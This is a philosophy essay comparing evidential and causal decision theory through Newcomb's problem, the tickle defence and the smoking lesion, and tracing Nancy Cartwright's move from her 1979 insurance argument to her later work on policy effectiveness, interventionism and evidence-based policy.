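According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem is that people who do so end up richer. The insurance example shows why this doesn't persuade causal decision theorists. Policyholders in the table also do better on average than people without a policy, by 65 to 53.3. But among people with the same health background, those without a policy always do better by 5 because they save the premium. Policyholders do better overall only because more of them were healthy to begin with. In a passage that Price quotes, Lewis similarly described people who take one box as "richly pre-rewarded". He also accepted that his opponents could remain unpersuaded without being inconsistent.

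### What the agent already knows

An evidential theorist can agree that buying the policy is pointless. Armendt's *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* names Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober as the most thorough defenders of the view that evidential decision theory gives the right answers without appealing to causation. Their approach belongs to a family of arguments called the "tickle defence".

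According to the argument, a lesion can affect a deliberate choice only through the person's beliefs and desires. If it made her smoke directly, smoking would not be a choice. The lesion might, for instance, give her a craving, the "tickle" that gives the argument its name. She can notice the craving before she decides. Once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion.

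Suppose everyone with the lesion has the craving and nobody else does. In the relabelled table, a person who has the craving has a 0.40 chance of avoiding cancer whether or not she smokes, so the evidential rule gives 40 for smoking and 35 for abstaining. For a person without the craving, the values are 80 and 75, so both rules now recommend smoking in either case.

Eells's original 1982 defence of evidential decision theory assumed that a common cause screens off its effects from one another. Eells and Sober dropped that assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986) and concluded that the theory rests on assumptions about rational deliberation, not about the nature of causality.

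The defence works well for the insurance example. Cartwright knew that she was a college teacher before she opened the letter. If TIAA's customers live longer only because they are college teachers, a teacher who buys a policy learns nothing from doing so about how long she will live. Knowing her occupation may not be enough, since the more careful professors might also be the ones who buy insurance. But she also knows something about her habits and medical history. In the invented table, for someone who knows her health background, the values of buying and not buying are 75 and 80 if it is favourable, and 35 and 40 if it is not. Under the evidential rule, she should not buy in either case. To challenge the rule, we would need a health factor that leads people to buy policies but that they can't detect from anything they know about themselves.

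The example refutes the practice of measuring an act's effectiveness by a conditional probability taken from the whole population, which was Cartwright's stated target. It does not refute evidential decision theory, which tells people to use their own degrees of belief given everything they know. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argued more generally that familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory, because the two theories agree in normal circumstances. He rejected the causal theory on other grounds, including its complexity and its implication that in some situations every possible act would be irrational.

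The smoking lesion is harder for the evidential side, because we can stipulate that the agent cannot detect it. Stalnaker did so in 1972, when he wrote that the smoker has no independent way of finding out whether he has the relevant temperament. Lewis accepted that the tickle defence succeeds for a fully rational agent who knows her own mind, but replied that decision theory should also be able to advise people who don't know their own minds. Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, similarly sees no good reason to think that a rational person must know all her own desires. An act still has an expected utility, even though someone who doesn't know her own desires may be unable to work it out.

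Papineau tried to construct a case that no evidential theorist could handle. Arlo Costa quotes and discusses it in a review of *The Roots of Reason*. In this case, an undetectable chemical in some people's blood causes cancer and also makes them more likely to smoke, whatever they decide. Smoking itself is harmless. The probabilities of smoking are as follows.

| | Has the chemical | Lacks the chemical |
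|---|---|---|
| Decides to smoke | 99.9% | 95% |
| Decides not to smoke | 40% | 1% |

If half the population has the chemical and half of each group decides to smoke, about 59 per cent of smokers have the chemical, compared with 37 per cent of non-smokers. Smoking is then bad news, and Papineau thought evidential decision theorists had no good way to recommend it.

Arlo Costa replied that they can evaluate the *decision* to smoke. Whether people have the chemical is independent of what they decide, so exactly half of those who decide to smoke have it, the same as among those who decide not to. Deciding to smoke is therefore not bad news. Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, gives a similar answer to such cases. Schwarz reports him as holding that the agent is really choosing whether to *try* to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the faulty gene.

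This answer seems right for Papineau's chemical, which interferes only after the decision. It would not help if a hidden condition influenced the decision itself through a desire the agent couldn't recognise. People seem to misjudge their own motives, so the tickle defence probably fails for some versions of the smoking lesion, even though it works for the life-insurance example.

### Which explains which?

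Price offers a compromise between the two theories that challenges Cartwright's argument in a different way. He sides with the causal theorists in realistic cases and explains why evidential theorists should too, but he recommends taking one box in the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem. He reaches both conclusions by holding that part of what makes a relation causal is that beliefs about it should guide the conditional probabilities an agent uses in deciding. If taking one box really is good evidence that the million is there, even from the chooser's own point of view, Price regards this as a strange case of causation rather than evidence without causation.

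Price and Liu ask whether it is rational to do A in order to achieve B because A causes B, or whether A counts as a cause of B because it is rational to do A in order to achieve B. Cartwright gave the first answer, on which buying the policy is an ineffective way to live longer because of the causal laws. Price prefers the second, on which the reason we deny that the policy lengthens life is that a person deciding whether to buy it should not treat her own purchase as a sign of a long life.

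Both answers give the same advice about the policy. But a defender of the second must explain, without appealing to what causes long life, why buying the policy should not count as a sign of it. The tickle defence explains this when the agent knows enough about herself. When she does not, as when an undetectable lesion influences her decision to smoke, Cartwright's order of explanation looks more natural, because the obvious reason to ignore the bad news is that smoking does not cause the cancer.

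## Why did Cartwright later reject her own argument?

In 1979 Cartwright thought that introducing a cause of one's goal was always an effective strategy. Thirty years later, in her presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association, she called this a mistake. A test for causes compares cases that differ in the cause and in nothing else that matters, but people who carry out a strategy usually change several things at once. She still believed that effectiveness depends on more than associations, but she no longer thought causal laws were an especially good guide to it.

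Cartwright had voiced similar doubts earlier. In a 2007 conference paper, *Hunting Causes and Using Them*, she and Efstathiou complained that nearly every theory of causation starts either from a method for finding causes or from a way of using them. A theory of the first kind gives no assurance that the causal laws we find will be of any use.

### The mistake

Cartwright found the flaw in her old assumption that a strategy will work if it raises the chance of the goal among cases alike in all the other causes. The assumption had looked safe because of a simple fact about probability. For an action A, a result R and a background situation K,

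P(R | K) = P(R | A and K) P(A | K) + P(R | not-A and K) P(not-A | K).

The overall chance of R is an average of its chance with A and its chance without A. If R is more likely with A, making A more common seems bound to make R more common.

This reasoning fails if introducing A also changes K. It can fail even if K stays the same, because P describes a world in which A has a certain frequency. A world with more of A needs a new probability measure, and other probabilities may change too. Cartwright therefore proposed a new test, on which A is an effective strategy for R if

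P′(R | A and L) > P(R | not-A and K).

Here K and P describe the situation and the probabilities before the action, while L and P′ describe them afterwards.

Her example of policymakers being misled by a true causal law was California's programme to improve reading scores by cutting class sizes. The state cut them everywhere within a short time, without enough qualified teachers or classrooms. According to Cartwright, poor teachers and facilities offset the benefit of smaller classes, and the most disadvantaged schools generally got the worst teachers. The invented figures below give the share of pupils who read well.

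| Teachers | Large classes | Small classes |
|---|---|---|
| Well qualified | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Poorly qualified | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Small classes add ten points with either kind of teacher, so they pass the test in CC. But a school that goes from large classes with well-qualified teachers to small classes with poorly qualified ones stays at 0.60. Both sides of the new test equal 0.60, which correctly implies that the strategy is ineffective.

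Keeping K fixed is still not enough to make CC a reliable guide to action. Cartwright listed three further conditions:

1. The action must not add or remove any of the other causal laws that govern R.
2. It must not destroy the causal law that connects A with R.
3. P(R | A and K) and P(R | not-A and K) must stay the same.

Acting on a causal law can destroy it. Winding up a toy soldier makes it march, for instance, but winding it too tightly breaks the mechanism. The economist Robert Lucas thought that governments often make this kind of mistake. Economic regularities arise from individual people's decisions, and a policy based on a regularity can change those decisions and so destroy the regularity. A good test of a causal law is designed to leave the law unchanged, since otherwise it would not be testing that law, but a policy based on the law may change it.

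The new formula is more realistic than CC but harder to use, because nobody can observe L or P′ before acting. It also assumes that the old situation would have continued without the action. If California had been about to improve its reading lessons anyway, scores could have risen after the cuts but not because of them.

### Hampshire's purchase

Cartwright also argued that a correlation can guide action even when it is not causal. While teaching at Stanford, she married the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who was retiring from Oxford and had a job offer there. She worried whether he really wanted to leave Oxford. By her account, he assured her that he would live longer if he bought TIAA insurance, and he was right, because he would be buying it by becoming a professor in California, "freed from the miasma of the Thames Valley".

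Suppose life in Oxford had put Hampshire in the unfavourable health group of the invented insurance table, and moving would put him in the favourable one. His chance of a long life would rise from 0.40 to 0.80. CC and SC leave out this gain because they hold his health background fixed, but the new formula allows the background to change from unfavourable (K) to favourable (L). The original correlation is in the right direction but understates his gain, since policyholders in the table are only 17 percentage points more likely to have a long life than other people.

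An obvious reply is that the effective act is taking the job. Hampshire's chance of a long life would still be 0.80 if he moved without buying the policy, and still 0.40 if he could somehow buy it and stay in Oxford. In this story, moving to California causes longer life and buying the policy doesn't, just as TIAA told Cartwright. With a long life worth 100 and a premium of 5, as before, moving without the policy is worth 80 and moving with it is worth 75. Hampshire's statement predicts well what would happen if he bought the policy in the way he had in mind, but it gives him no reason to buy one once he arrives.

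Another weakness of the example is that Hampshire was already an Oxford academic, and Cartwright says earlier in the address that being a college professor does not itself cause longevity. The benefit would have to come from leaving the Thames Valley, which isn't why TIAA's customers in general live longer. So he would be relying on a different association from the one in the letter.

Her steering example is better. A pilot steers an aircraft by keeping a needle centred on a dial. The needle doesn't turn the aircraft, but the mechanism is built so that the pilot can centre the needle only by adjusting something that controls both the needle and the aircraft's direction. One can again reply that the effective act is moving the controls, but the pilot may not know how the mechanism works, and "keep the needle centred" may be the only instruction the pilot can follow.

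The instruction is reliable only if the pilot centres the needle by using the controls. Opening the dial and pushing the needle with a finger would not change the aircraft's course. So we need causal information to know when we can rely on the relation between needle and direction, even though that relation is not a causal law. This fits the conclusion Cartwright kept, that we cannot tell from associations alone which strategies work.

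The class-size case also depends on how we describe the act. In the invented table, smaller classes improve reading, but cutting class sizes across a whole state at once does not, because it causes a shortage of good teachers. CC leaves an action's own effects out of K, so it could give the right answer for the act under this fuller description. So one could defend the 1979 link between causes and strategies by always describing the act in full. Cartwright's practical complaint would still stand, because we would need causal laws about acts such as sudden statewide programmes, which researchers have seldom tested.

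### Invariance and nomological machines

A popular remedy is to act only on causal laws that are invariant, meaning that they still hold when we act on them. Cartwright agreed that this would work, but pointed out that causation then plays no special role. Following the philosopher Sandra Mitchell, she argued that any relation that holds under the action we actually perform will predict the result equally well, whether or not it is causal. The relation need not have held in the past, as long as the prediction comes true this time.

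It is hard to know in advance which relations will stay true. Statistical tests can show whether a relation held across several sets of data, but not whether it will hold under a new policy. Cartwright thought it better to look for what produces the relation, usually a nomological machine, the kind of stable arrangement that Hoefer had used in his reply to her.

Pushing a lever on a toaster browns the bread, and pushing a similar lever on the floor of a car makes the car accelerate. Most other levers do neither. To predict what a lever will do, we have to know which machine it belongs to, and we often learn this from labels, manuals, or trial and error. Some machines are natural. A nasturtium seed is built in such a way that it produces a seedling when given water, air, warmth and sometimes light, while a basketball given the same things does not sprout.

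Cartwright's other reason for studying these machines is that people can rebuild them. She and Efstathiou took an example from John Stuart Mill, whose opponents thought that being a woman made someone a bad leader. Even if such a regularity held for centuries, it depended on how society raised and educated women, so changing society could end it. A reformer who looked only for fixed laws would overlook this possibility.

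Cartwright explained machines by the powers of their parts and the rules by which those powers combine, and she denied that these are further causal laws. She rejected the alternative of mentioning the machine in each law, as in "in a working toaster, pushing the lever browns the bread", because the list of such laws would be endless and unsystematic, and would obscure how we make new laws by assembling parts in new ways.

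This denial is open to doubt, because it is hard to say what the power to brown bread is without mentioning what it causes. If Cartwright is right, though, her conclusion has changed more than she admits. In 1979 she argued that the world must contain causal laws as well as associations, whereas in 2009 she gives that role mostly to powers.

### The interventionist reply

Cartwright's main opponents in the address were philosophers and scientists who connect causation with manipulation, among them James Woodward and Judea Pearl. Earlier theories of this kind relied on the idea of a free human action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability* describes as an inadequate basis. Woodward replaced it with the idea of an intervention. Marcellesi (2016), in *Causation and Experimentation from Philosophy to Evidence-Based Policy*, gives four conditions for an event to be an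 intervention on X with respect to Y: it must cause X, override X's other causes, affect Y only through X (if at all), and be statistically independent of every cause of Y that works by another route. Woodward treats an intervention as a physical event, whereas Pearl represents it as a change to a formal model.

An interventionist can say that Hampshire's plan changes both his insurance and where he lives, and so is not an intervention on his insurance. Moving would lengthen his life even if he kept his current policy, and changing the policy alone would have no effect. California likewise changed both class size and teacher quality. Anyone who had the invented school table and knew that both would change could have predicted that the share of good readers would stay at 0.60. On this view, policymakers needed more causal information.

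This is a good reply as long as the figures in the table stay fixed when several factors change together. Cartwright's three conditions require this stability, and she complained that Pearl assumes it without explaining how to recognise it.

Marcellesi, whose dissertation committee Cartwright chaired, raises a different problem. Mary has a fever and is deciding whether to take aspirin. Her fever makes her more likely both to take the aspirin and to have a fever an hour later. Her decision is therefore correlated with a cause of the later fever that doesn't work through the aspirin, so it violates Woodward's independence condition and isn't an intervention. On Woodward's theory, to know that aspirin relieves fevers is to know what would happen under an intervention. Marcellesi concludes that the theory can't explain why this knowledge is useful to Mary.

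He thinks the same is true whenever people adopt a treatment because of the problem it is meant to solve. Tennessee introduced a class-size programme in 1985 because test scores were low, and low scores tend to persist. The governor's decision was therefore not an intervention, although scores did improve.

Marcellesi contrasts Woodward's theory with Cartwright's 1979 theory, without claiming that Cartwright's is correct. CC compares people in Mary's situation who take aspirin with people in that situation who don't. What prompted Mary to take it makes no difference to this comparison.

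Interventionists can argue in a similar way. Mary knows that she has a fever, and among people who all have the same fever, the decision to take aspirin is no longer correlated with having one. If aspirin works in the same way whether people take it because of an experimenter or because of a headache, Mary can predict its effect from what an intervention would do. Marcellesi is right that Woodward's definition does not supply this extra assumption. But CC needs a similar one, because Cartwright herself objected in 2009 that acting on a causal law may change the situation or the law. The assumption is safe when one person takes aspirin, but it was not safe for California.

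### Will it work here?

In a later address, *Will This Policy Work for You?*, Cartwright (2012) distinguished "it works somewhere" from "it will work for us". A randomised trial, which assigns treatment by lottery, can establish the first claim. To establish the second, she argued, we need a causal principle that holds in both places, the supporting factors the policy needs to work, a description of the policy at the right level of abstraction, and an unbroken chain of steps from the policy to its result.

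She modelled the supporting factors with the equation

Y = a + bX + W,

where Y is the outcome for one person, X is the treatment, *a* is that person's starting level and W represents causes that act separately from X. The term *b* is the difference the treatment makes to that person, which depends on the supporting factors. A trial that gives X the value 1 for some people and 0 for others measures the average of *b* among its participants. Except by coincidence, the average will be the same elsewhere only if the supporting factors are present there in the same combinations and proportions.

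Cartwright's main example was a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that included teaching pregnant women how to feed their children better. World Bank evaluators credited it and other nutrition programmes with half to three quarters of the fall in malnutrition in the areas it covered. A project in Bangladesh copied it, but after six years malnutrition was as common in the areas with the project as in those without it, although carers in the project areas knew more about looking after children.

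Weinberger's *Evidence-Based Policy* (2014) reviews a book of the same name by Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, which covers the same topic. The book compares California, which was short of teachers and classrooms, with Tennessee, which wasn't and where smaller classes had worked. Weinberger agrees that looking for missing supporting factors can show that a plan will fail. But he points out that we can't use it to predict how well a plan will work in a state that has enough teachers to run it but fewer per pupil than Tennessee had.

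Cartwright and Hardie suggest that the Bangladesh project failed because mothers-in-law, not mothers, distribute the family's food there. The lesson from Tamil Nadu should then have been to educate whoever controls the food. Weinberger objects that if mothers in Tamil Nadu also supervise the children, the results there fit "educate whoever supervises the child" equally well, which could mean teaching somebody else in Bangladesh. He proposes measuring each step by which a programme has its effect. In Tamil Nadu, such a study might have shown whether mothers' control of the food was what mattered.
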